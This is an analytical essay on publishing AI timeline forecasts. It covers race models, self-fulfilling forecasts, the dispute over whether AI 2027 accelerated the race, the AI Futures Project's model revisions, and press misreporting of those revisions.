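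Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that ignorance is at least as safe as private information, but they found public information more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, the ranking of public and private information changes at an *m* of about 6. Two states that know they are closely matched have a strong reason to cut corners if a tiny lead settles the race. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains them little, and both quickly become more careful. Public information still has a benefit in such a race, because a state that learns it is far behind has no reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues left luck out, which made public information look worse than it would be in a race whose outcome is hard to predict.

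### From rivals' capabilities to dates

Both models concern what competitors know about one another's capabilities. A company that reads "2029" in a forecast doesn't learn whether it is ahead or behind. The results therefore apply to forecast dates only if a date changes something else in the model, which it could do in at least three ways.

Teams could learn from a forecast date how hard AI is to build. Armstrong and colleagues defend their no-information case by pointing out that real organisations know their resources but not how hard AI is, so in effect they don't know their own capability. A convincing forecast would give them part of the missing information and move them towards the private-information case. In the third row of the table, going from no information to private information raises the risk from 0% to 33%.

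Publishing a forecast could also make the race seem more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid progress, or are sure of the key technical facts, probably also believe that small leads will settle the race. A confident forecast of a near date could therefore make states less careful, and could make public information about their rivals harmful rather than helpful. A forecast that is distant or very uncertain could do the opposite.

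Finally, an early date could bring in new competitors, which increases *n*.

Some forecasts do contain information about a particular competitor. The November 2026 forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher relied heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic, so other companies could learn something from them about Anthropic's progress. The models apply to those forecasts without the extra step.

The models leave out most of the good that a forecast might do, because a team can change only its own precautions. The teams can't agree to slow down together, and no government can make them. The models also allow for a race so intense, as µ approaches 0, that teams take no precautions, whatever they know. Kokotajlo assumes a race of roughly this kind when he argues for openness in the AI Futures Project essay on secret AGI development.

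The history of the atomic bomb offers some support for the link between forecast dates and racing. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important fission results. By 1942 the United States knew enough to forecast accurately how long a bomb would take. It then greatly increased spending, to 0.4% of GDP by 1944, and went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to growing certainty, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which would have made it hurry anyway.

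The missile example from Emery-Xu and colleagues involves a mistaken forecast. By 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four, compared with 40 American ones. A mistaken date can evidently contribute to a real arms race, but it can't fully explain this one, because the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it knew the truth. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model. The cases make the mechanism believable, but we can't use them to estimate how often forecasts have this effect.

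### Forecasts that come true because someone published them

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces economists' debate on this question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people's reactions could falsify them. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that his view was too pessimistic.

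Suppose economists announce a high price for wheat. Farmers plant more of it, and the price ends up lower than forecast. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises such a market as *p* = *R*(*P*), where *P* is the announced price, *p* is the resulting price and *R* describes how people react. A correct public forecast is a fixed point of *R*, meaning a price *P*\* for which *R*(*P*\*) = *P*\*. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a fixed point exists if *R* is continuous (a small change in the announcement never makes the result jump) and bounded (the result stays within limits).

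The same reasoning works for dates. Suppose a milestone will arrive between 2027 and 2100 whatever date anyone announces. If the announced date is 2027, the milestone can't arrive earlier, and if it is 2100, the milestone can't arrive later. As the announced date moves gradually from 2027 to 2100, it must match the resulting arrival date at some point, unless the arrival date jumps.

Here is an invented example. Everyone expects a milestone in 2035, and companies plan accordingly. If a trusted forecaster announces a date *A*, the milestone arrives at

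*T* = 2031 + 0.5(*A* − 2035).

Suppose a milestone will arrive in 2031 if a forecaster announces 2035 or says nothing, and each year taken off the 2035 date makes companies race harder and brings the milestone six months closer. A forecaster who keeps a 2031 forecast private will be right. But publishing 2031 moves the arrival to 2029, and publishing 2029 moves it to 2028. The only date that comes true when published is 2027, found by setting the arrival date *T* equal to the announced date *A*. A forecaster who announces 2027 will also be right, but the milestone will arrive four years earlier than if they had kept quiet.

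The forecaster would also need to know very accurately how strong the reaction would be. If each year taken off the announced date brought the milestone only three months closer, the correct announcement would be late 2029 instead of 2027. Palacio-Vera makes this objection to Grunberg and Modigliani's result, arguing that even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster can't find it without knowing how everyone will react, including how much they will believe it.

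There can also be more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a road because they expect everyone else to use it are hermits. Investors in AI could easily be trackers. Suppose they fund AI heavily only if they think other investors will. A trusted forecast that an AI milestone will arrive in 2029 might then bring in enough money for it to arrive that year, while a trusted forecast of 2040 might keep out enough money to delay it until 2040. Either forecast would be correct once published, so a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

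### Forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true

An early date could instead prompt a slowdown by making governments more cautious. If the sign in the example is reversed, so that *T* = 2031 − 0.5(*A* − 2035), each year taken off the announced date delays the milestone by six months. Announcing 2027 then delays the milestone until 2035. There is still one date that comes true if announced, about a third of the way through 2032.

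Governments don't usually react so smoothly, though. Suppose a government will impose a slowdown if the leading forecast is earlier than 2030, and do nothing otherwise. The milestone arrives in 2034 with the slowdown and in 2029 without it. If the forecaster announces 2029, the government imposes the slowdown and the milestone arrives five years later than forecast. If the forecaster announces 2034, the government does nothing and the milestone arrives five years earlier than forecast. No announced date can come true, because the government's reaction jumps at 2030, which violates Grunberg and Modigliani's continuity condition. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may also fail to exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

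Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always find predictions that are right on average, however abruptly people react to them, if the predictions can be partly random. In the example, the forecaster could announce a date just before 2030 a fifth of the time and a date just after it the rest of the time. The milestone would arrive in 2034 after the earlier announcement and in 2029 after the later one, so its average arrival date would be 2030. This approach might suit someone who makes thousands of similar forecasts, such as a hospital predicting which patients will develop heart disease. It wouldn't help much here, because superhuman AI will arrive for the first time only once, and either announcement would be wrong by about one year or four.

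Perdomo also shows that forecasts can be reliable in this sense and still be poor ones. For example, each bank in a group might fail exactly as often as a trusted forecaster says it will, because depositors act on the forecast. If the forecaster gives every bank a 50% chance of failing, half of them fail, and if the forecaster gives every bank a 0% chance, none do. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but depositors can't use the 50% forecasts to identify which banks will fail, and those forecasts cause half the banks to fail.

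Forecasters who are judged on accuracy can also have a reason to bias their forecasts. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds that when a decision-maker uses a forecast to set policy, a forecaster who knows exactly how the decision-maker will react can fully correct for the reaction, but uncertainty about it generally makes the best forecast a biased one. For example, if a bold forecast would provoke a large and unpredictable response, any date becomes harder to get right, so a cautious forecaster will choose one that provokes less. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* describes a related incentive. When predictions affect outcomes, forecasters can improve their scores both by being more accurate and by making the outcome easier to predict. A timeline forecaster with a reputation to protect might therefore publish a date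 late enough that no government acts on it.

### Whether *AI 2027* could speed up the race it describes

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race to superhuman AI, in April 2025. Saffron Huang, who researches the societal impacts of AI at Anthropic, was among those who soon criticized it for how it might influence the events it described. In a post quoted in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she called the attempt to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought the group's emphasis on its forecasting credentials, combined with a smooth and detailed story, would make readers feel that the events were more or less inevitable.

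Huang thought the scenario could influence events in two ways, each through different people. One is resignation, because people who might have changed the outcome may not try if they believe it is settled. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the scenario depressing. The other is hype. She compared the scenario to venture capital, where excitement about a company brings in money that helps it win its market. She wanted forecasters to point out the decisions that could change the course of events, and she didn't see why the group couldn't have waited and published its policy recommendations with the scenario.

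Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) anticipated part of this concern. They wrote in *AI 2027* that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gave it two endings, one of which includes a slowdown. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, they denied trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and said they hoped the events would not happen. This answers a charge about their motives, but a forecast can speed up a race regardless of what its authors hope.

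By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect the scenario to influence events very much, and he thought the recommendations would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to persuading a handful of powerful people. Huang answered that he probably underrated his influence. Within a few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, almost a million people had visited the scenario's website and members of the group had given a talk at OpenAI.

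In a mid-2025 interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo took the danger more seriously. He worried that AI companies would put *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors, and cite it to justify cutting corners on safety because of China or a careless competitor. He favored publishing anyway because he thought the companies were looking for excuses to do what they already wanted and would have found others without *AI 2027*. He also thought the benefits of public attention far outweighed this danger. He compared keeping quiet to noticing that a bus is heading for a cliff and telling nobody, in case the driver accelerates.

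The comparison works only if the people who hear the warning can slow AI development. A forecast that mostly reaches investors and company staff may do more to speed up the race than to slow it, while one that reaches voters and officials has a better chance of prompting a slowdown. Kokotajlo's first reason is strongest for the leading companies and weaker for investors and governments that had not yet formed a view. *AI 2027* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years, so they hardly needed the group's forecast.

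### What could show which effect is larger

Huang and Kokotajlo relied on judgement, and neither cited a measurement of how companies or officials had responded. The date when a superhuman AI researcher appears won't settle their disagreement. If one appears in 2027, the scenario may have helped to cause it, or may only have predicted it correctly. If one appears much later, the scenario may have prompted a successful slowdown, or may just have been wrong.

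Better evidence would come from the steps between publication and a faster race. If *AI 2027* sped up the race, some companies should have raised more money, ordered more computing power or shortened their safety tests after April 2025, and their staff should have cited the scenario as a reason in internal documents. If Kokotajlo is right that the companies only wanted an excuse, the same plans should appear in documents written before April. Outsiders rarely see such documents. Public spending figures are a poor substitute, because AI investment was growing quickly anyway and nobody knows what it would have been without the scenario.

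Researchers could also run experiments in which they show investors, engineers and officials the same milestone with randomly chosen dates, then ask how much they would spend or how long they would test a model before using it. The differences would give a rough estimate of how strongly people react (0.5 in the invented equation). To test Huang's worry about resignation, researchers could give everyone the same date but present it to some people as a story and to others as a table. Such experiments measure only what people say they would do, but they could show whether the same early date makes investors speed up and officials slow down.

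Measuring effort separately from results would also help, because a forecast can do the harm Huang feared even if its date turns out to be far too early. Japan's Fifth Generation target, for example, helped start a race even though it was not met.

### Why forecasters should state the response they assume

In the example with the 2030 threshold, either date would have been wrong if announced alone, but the forecaster could have accurately predicted 2029 without a slowdown and 2034 with one. That forecast would have been accurate whatever the government decided. It would also have shown the government the effect of a slowdown, which a single date could not.

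The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* uses dates in this way. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments act decisively. When it came out in July 2026, Semafor described it as advocating that the two countries cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. The scenario came out more than a year after the forecast and contained the recommendations Huang had asked for.

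*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government because officials are meant to use the scenarios to test policies. If the scenarios already included a policy, officials couldn't see what difference it made. Readers who know this won't mistake the scenarios for predictions of what will happen after the government has acted.

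A forecaster who also gives an overall probability should say whether it accounts for the effect of publishing the forecast. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a milestone has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If the forecast stays private, the chance of a slowdown is 20%, and the overall chance of arrival by 2030 is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 60%. If publishing the forecast raises the chance of a slowdown to 40%, the overall chance drops to 50%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Readers who see only the two overall figures might think the forecaster had become less impressed by AI progress.

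Publication can also change the 70%, which depends on how much the companies invest and how cautious they are. If publication makes them race harder, the milestone becomes more likely by 2030 even if no government acts. The forecaster should therefore state their assumptions about company spending as well as policy, so that if either changes after publication, readers can work out which part of the forecast needs revising.

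## Writing, publishing and revising a public forecast

Readers need to be able to use a public forecast, check it and compare it with the next version. To make this possible, the forecaster needs to define the milestone, give the full probability distribution, state the conditions, publish the model, invite criticism, keep to a schedule of updates and record every change. The AI Futures Project has done all of this at some point since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, though sometimes late or only after a mistake. Its forecast dates have moved later and then earlier again.

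### Defining the milestone

A vague milestone makes a forecast impossible to score, and even small differences in wording can change the date by decades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives an example from the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that were better at every task could presumably do every job, and the 69-year gap reflects the wording of the questions more than expectations about AI. The answers also depended on whether the survey asked for the probability of arrival by a given year or the year by which that probability would reach a given level.

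The AI Futures Project has largely replaced "AGI" with narrower milestones, but it has twice changed which one it emphasises. In April 2025 it emphasised the "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a coding staff 30 times the size of an AI company's, with every coder as good as the company's best and working 30 times faster. It had switched to the Automated Coder, which is somewhat easier to reach, by the end of that year, and to the superhuman AI researcher, which is harder, in November 2026.

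Readers who notice only the date of a forecast can mistake a new milestone for a change of mind, or miss a real change of mind. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027. That November, he expected a superhuman AI researcher, which is a harder milestone, in 2027. A reader who confused the two milestones would think his forecast had hardly changed, when he now expected the superhuman AI researcher at least a year earlier than before.

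A badly chosen measure often causes trouble only when the authors grade themselves. *AI 2027* predicted how much attention the public would pay to AI, and its authors graded that prediction using a survey. By August 2026 the survey showed no increase. The authors thought people were obviously paying more attention and wondered whether they should have chosen another measure. A reader objected that he trusted the survey more, because the authors mostly met people who cared about AI. The authors agreed that people should generally trust the measure they had chosen over their impressions.

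### Giving the whole distribution

Most timeline forecasts are lopsided. A milestone can't arrive before today but might take many decades, so the most likely date comes before the median. In an invented example, a forecaster in April 2025 uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The median wait is 4 years, and sigma, which sets the spread of the dates, is 0.8.

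| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 4 × e^(−0.8²) = 2.1 years | May 2027 |
| Median | 4 years | April 2029 |
| Mean | 4 × e^(0.8²/2) = 5.5 years | October 2030 |
| 80% interval | 4 × e^(±1.28 × 0.8), or 1.4 to 11.2 years | September 2026 to mid-2036 |
| Chance by the end of 2027 | Φ(ln(2.75/4)/0.8) = Φ(−0.47) | 32% |

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The most likely single year for the milestone is 2027, with a 17% chance, but there is a 68% chance that it will arrive after 2027.

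Suppose a forecaster's median date for an AI milestone is April 2029. A newspaper that reports "Expert predicts AI milestone in 2027" has named a year that the forecaster thinks is probably too early. If fast progress then leads the forecaster to move the median to April 2028, a reporter who remembers the first headline might write "Expert delays AI milestone to 2028", although the forecast is now a year earlier than it was.

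The median can also move without any news about AI. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the forecaster can rule out the earliest 15% of the distribution. The median of what remains is November 2029, seven months later than before.

When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, its title year was already earlier than Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since late 2022, but he moved it to 2028 in February 2025. Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* disclosed the difference on launch day and explained that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning that about four-fifths of the probability was on slower outcomes.

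The scenario's website mentioned the later median in a footnote, but many people saw only the title. The LessWrong post *My AI predictions for 2027* called the group's predictions "way off", and its author imagined gloating over them at Christmas 2027. Kokotajlo replied that the whole group also expected AI to take longer than 2027, and asked for the critic's own median. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's introduction explaining that 2027 had been the mode and their medians were somewhat later.

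A median on its own isn't enough either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these distributions for the Automated Coder in August 2026:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

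The three forecasts were close on how soon it could happen but differed by 40 years on how long it might take. A government deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival would reach much the same conclusion from any of them, but it could not tell this from the medians alone.

### Stating the conditions

Before August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some authors had been assuming no slowdown. In August, Lifland and colleagues made all their forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible.

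This solved one problem, but readers now can't be sure that the August and April dates assume the same conditions. An author who had previously allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date without having learned anything about AI. A forecaster who changes a condition should publish the new forecast under both the old and new conditions at least once.

An unclear condition in a forecast matters most when somebody does slow AI down. If the predicted date then passes without the event, the forecaster can claim that the forecast assumed no slowdown, and critics can dispute this, because readers can't tell from the published text who is right.

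### Publishing the model and inviting criticism

Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people before they published *AI 2027*. They released research supplements and the code for their timelines model, and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The most detailed criticism of the model was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025).

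One of the group's two methods used METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters chose a horizon that would correspond to a superhuman coder and extrapolated until AI reached it. In roughly 40% of their simulations the growth was "superexponential", with each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. The horizon started at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months, so *n* doublings would take

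4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months.

As *n* grows, this approaches 45 months. The first ten doublings take about 29 months, and the infinitely many after them take another 16 in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. One Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

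titotal accepted that such a curve could be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but found no good evidence for choosing it. The 10% figure was among the most influential numbers in the model, yet the simulations treated it as certain. Parts of the written explanation didn't match the code. One argument for faster growth even pointed the other way. The authors had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. If so, release dates make recent progress look faster than it was.

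Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty, dropped the argument about release dates, and admitted that a graph they had posted on Twitter did not show a typical run of their model. They also agreed that they should have explained more clearly where they had used judgement to adjust the results. But they still thought that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility and that their forecast was the best available, and they challenged others to produce a better one. At first they said the criticism wouldn't significantly change their median, then edited the reply to say that it might. A revised version of the model gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, with a 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

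Other readers disagreed about how much the flaws mattered. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the criticism but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. He also thought the critique's title didn't need the word "bad". *The practical value of flawed models* describes having already run the code and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but having missed how strange the curve was. Publishing code doesn't guarantee that the first people who run it will find the errors.

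Titotal was largely right about the model's structure, and the group later replaced the model. But the new model gave much later dates, which the group abandoned in November 2026. A badly built model can come close to the right date, and closer than a better model does. Outsiders can judge how a published model works long before anyone can check its prediction.

The replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, is harder to check because it has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight, partly because complicated models are harder to understand and easier to overfit to past data. It also points out that one of the 33, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some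 of its parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. A forecaster with a model like this should tell readers which few guesses affect the forecast most, since hardly anyone will test all 33 parameters.

Readers also need to know whether a date came from the model or from its author. In April 2025 the model's median date for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's estimates, was December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. The scenario's supplements hardly explained such adjustments, but in December 2025 each author listed them. Kokotajlo also disclosed that he had private information that pushed him towards somewhat earlier dates, and that he planned to revisit his forecast within about three months.

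A complicated model can produce two different "median" dates, depending on whether the forecaster runs it thousands of times with varying parameters and takes the middle result, or runs it once with every parameter at its median. Suppose a milestone requires two independent stages, each with a median of two years and a sigma of 0.8. The single run gives four years, but the median of the many runs is about 4.6, because long delays in either stage add more time than quick successes save.

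### What each update changed

The table gives the main medians for each milestone. The group abbreviates Top-Expert-Dominating AI as TED-AI, and this is what it means by "AGI" when it compares its past forecasts.

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED-AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
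| Automated Coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025, the new model moved the group's dates later, mostly because the old one had been wrong. When the group ran both models with Lifland's median parameters and the old milestone, the superhuman coder, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributed about two of those five years to a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research. The old model had left out diminishing returns and had a bug that made the early speed-ups too large. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added a year, as did including the computing power needed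 for experiments. Changes to other parameters added the last year. Of that, 0.6 years came from AI's time horizon growing more slowly than expected, the only part of the delay due to disappointing progress.

The AI Futures Project also described what would change its forecasts. Kokotajlo wrote that he would move to earlier dates if AI companies' revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, or if benchmark trends kept their pace or accelerated. He would move to later dates if revenue only doubled. Readers could then check whether he revised his forecast as he had said he would.

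In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon took to double, from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, because new models had kept to the fast trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. This second revision was a judgement about what the measurements meant, and someone could accept all the new data without agreeing with him.

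In August 2026, the group added two methods that did not depend on time horizons. One extrapolated AI companies' revenue and the other "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. The group assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so it had to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, which makes the date earlier.

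Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the parameters for each method, and the authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

The largest change came in November 2026, after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up and guessed that AI was the main cause. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster than the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned that the post might contain errors and asked readers for corrections. They also listed possible reasons for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find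 the reason, the model's new dates deserve less weight than its detail might suggest.

### Keeping a schedule and a record

In April 2026 the group tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. The next update, titled "Q2.5", came four and a half months later because the group had been busy finishing *AI 2040* and a proposal for regulation. The one after that took less than three months. A schedule matters because a forecaster who publishes only after dramatic news will leave out the months when nothing changed, so the forecast will look less stable to readers than it is. A forecaster who is too busy for a full update can publish a single line confirming that the old dates still stand.

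Updates can also be too slow. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* criticised people for changing their forecasts only after METR's report, rather than months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving. The AI Futures Project had deliberately given such statements little weight. That was reasonable, since companies benefit from sounding close to a breakthrough, but it meant waiting for outside confirmation of what the companies had already said.

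A run of revisions in the same direction can be a sign that a forecaster is updating too slowly, because nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision if the forecaster weighs evidence well. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and then his dates moved earlier in three updates in a row. These runs suggest that he may have reacted too little each time. But three revisions will all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, and medians tend to drift later while a milestone fails to arrive. Checking for runs works better on the probability of arrival by a fixed date, which a forecaster can report in every update.

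The group's early record-keeping was poor. In June 2025 Lifland put a revised timelines model on the *AI 2027* website without announcing it. titotal, who had already written most of the critique, had to link to an archived copy of the old version so that readers could see what the critique was about. Lifland apologised. Since then the group has usually dated its corrections. In the December post, for example, the authors noted that on January 8 they fixed a graph and moved the new model's dates slightly later.

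In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a much fuller record, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI since 2018, with the original statements where they could be found. Kokotajlo's median went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. The record marks some early entries as guesses, because Kokotajlo had given only a probability for 2040 and his median had to be inferred. Lifland had also forgotten why he changed his forecast in mid-2024, and a sentence written at the time would have preserved the reason.

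Forecasters can also keep a record by grading their old predictions. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average relied mainly on benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group's own estimate put AI's speed-up of research at only 17% of the predicted amount. A member of the group replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Both figures were correct, but the scenario looked nearly on track or far behind depending on which measures were used. Forecasters can avoid much of this argument by publishing the measures and their weights with the original forecast.

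### How the press reported the revisions

The December 2025 model led to a series of misleading news stories. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and a version of the story appeared as Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project identified three kinds of error in stories by the Guardian, the Independent and others:

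- Some implied that the group had been confident that AI would reach a milestone in 2027.
- Some compared the old mode with a new date that the model gave when every parameter was at its median.
- Some presented the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the default settings were Lifland's.

Together, these errors can mislead readers about the size and cause of a revision. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and superintelligence in 2034, so a reader could easily conclude that he had pushed superintelligence back by seven years. Most of the change in the model came from correcting it, but readers would probably assume that AI had fallen short of his expectations.

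Several stories contained information that should have prevented the mistake. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's statement that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". Antena 3's Romanian version of the Guardian's story, *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"), explained that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate and that other team members had later dates. But it still contrasted 2027 with the early 2030s. Kokotajlo's December forecast had become less certain in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would not exist even in 2050.

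The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or new modes prominently. It changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's. In the comments on the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group reported that it had written to each publication's contact address. Only one publication replied, denying that its article contained any error. Another commenter advised the group to write directly to the journalists and their editors.

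Corrections after publication evidently achieved little, so a forecaster should make the right comparison easy for reporters to copy from the start. The first paragraph of an update could read, "Kokotajlo's median for AGI has moved from 2028 to December 2030, mainly because we corrected our model." This sentence gives one person's median for one milestone before and after the update, and the main reason it changed.

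Coverage of the November 2026 update was sometimes better. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, announced in its headline that a former OpenAI researcher had changed his position and that a superhuman AI researcher might arrive the following year. The text correctly compared the new forecast with Kokotajlo's earlier 50% chance of the same milestone before 2029, included the condition about a slowdown, and warned that METR's estimate of AI's share of the speed-up was a guess. The update had made this easy by putting the old figure, the new one and the condition near the top.

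### Scenarios, surveys and interactive models

A forecaster can present the same dates as a story, as survey results or as a model that readers can adjust. A story can reach a large audience, and a single video about *AI 2027* got millions of views. A member of the AI Futures Project later wrote that its format, a website combining a scenario with diagrams and expandable explanations, had worked "way better than we expected". But a story has to put each event on a particular date, so readers see one sequence of events and not the slower ones that its authors thought were more likely in total. Each added detail also makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly as told. Supplementary research can make the story seem even more certain than it is. titotal suspected that people took *AI 2027* seriously because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous,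 which few of them would have checked.

A survey shows disagreement better, but its results depend heavily on the wording. Even the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave 2047 for one milestone and 2116 for another that sounds almost the same, so a newspaper could truthfully report either date as what AI experts expect. Survey organisations can reduce this problem by asking about the same milestone in several ways and publishing all the answers.

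An interactive model lets readers replace an assumption they reject and see how much the date changes, which neither of the other formats allows. Someone who doubts that time horizons will grow superexponentially can turn that assumption off. The group did not intend its model for as wide an audience as *AI 2027*, but journalists used it and reported the default date as if it were the forecast. Changing the default to Kokotajlo's settings means they will at least credit the right person. A better design might show no date until the reader has chosen a forecaster, and then show the whole distribution.

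The evidence on how readers understand these formats is mostly mistakes that somebody happened to notice. It can't show which format misleads the largest share of readers, because *AI 2027* had far more readers than the model and so more chances to be misread. If researchers compare reactions to a story and a table to test Huang's worry about resignation, they could also ask participants for the chance of arrival by 2027 and the date by which arrival is as likely as not.

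Until someone does, a forecaster can use a story to reach people and display the probabilities prominently. For the invented forecast above, the line under the title could be "2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 68% chance that it will take longer."

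## What AI companies tell investors, regulators and the public

AI companies also predict when advanced AI will arrive, but they seldom publish a probability distribution or a model with the date. They usually give the date in a livestream, a pitch to investors or a submission to a government, often alongside a request for money or a policy. A company can sound more certain to one audience than to another. Few laws require companies to forecast anything. The main exception is a European code of practice, whose signatories give their estimates to a regulator confidentially.

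| Date | Speaker and audience | Claim about timing | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Anthropic to private investors | Whoever trains the best 2025/26 models will be too far ahead to catch | Raising money |
| March 2025 | Anthropic to the White House | Powerful AI could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | Influencing the government's AI plan |
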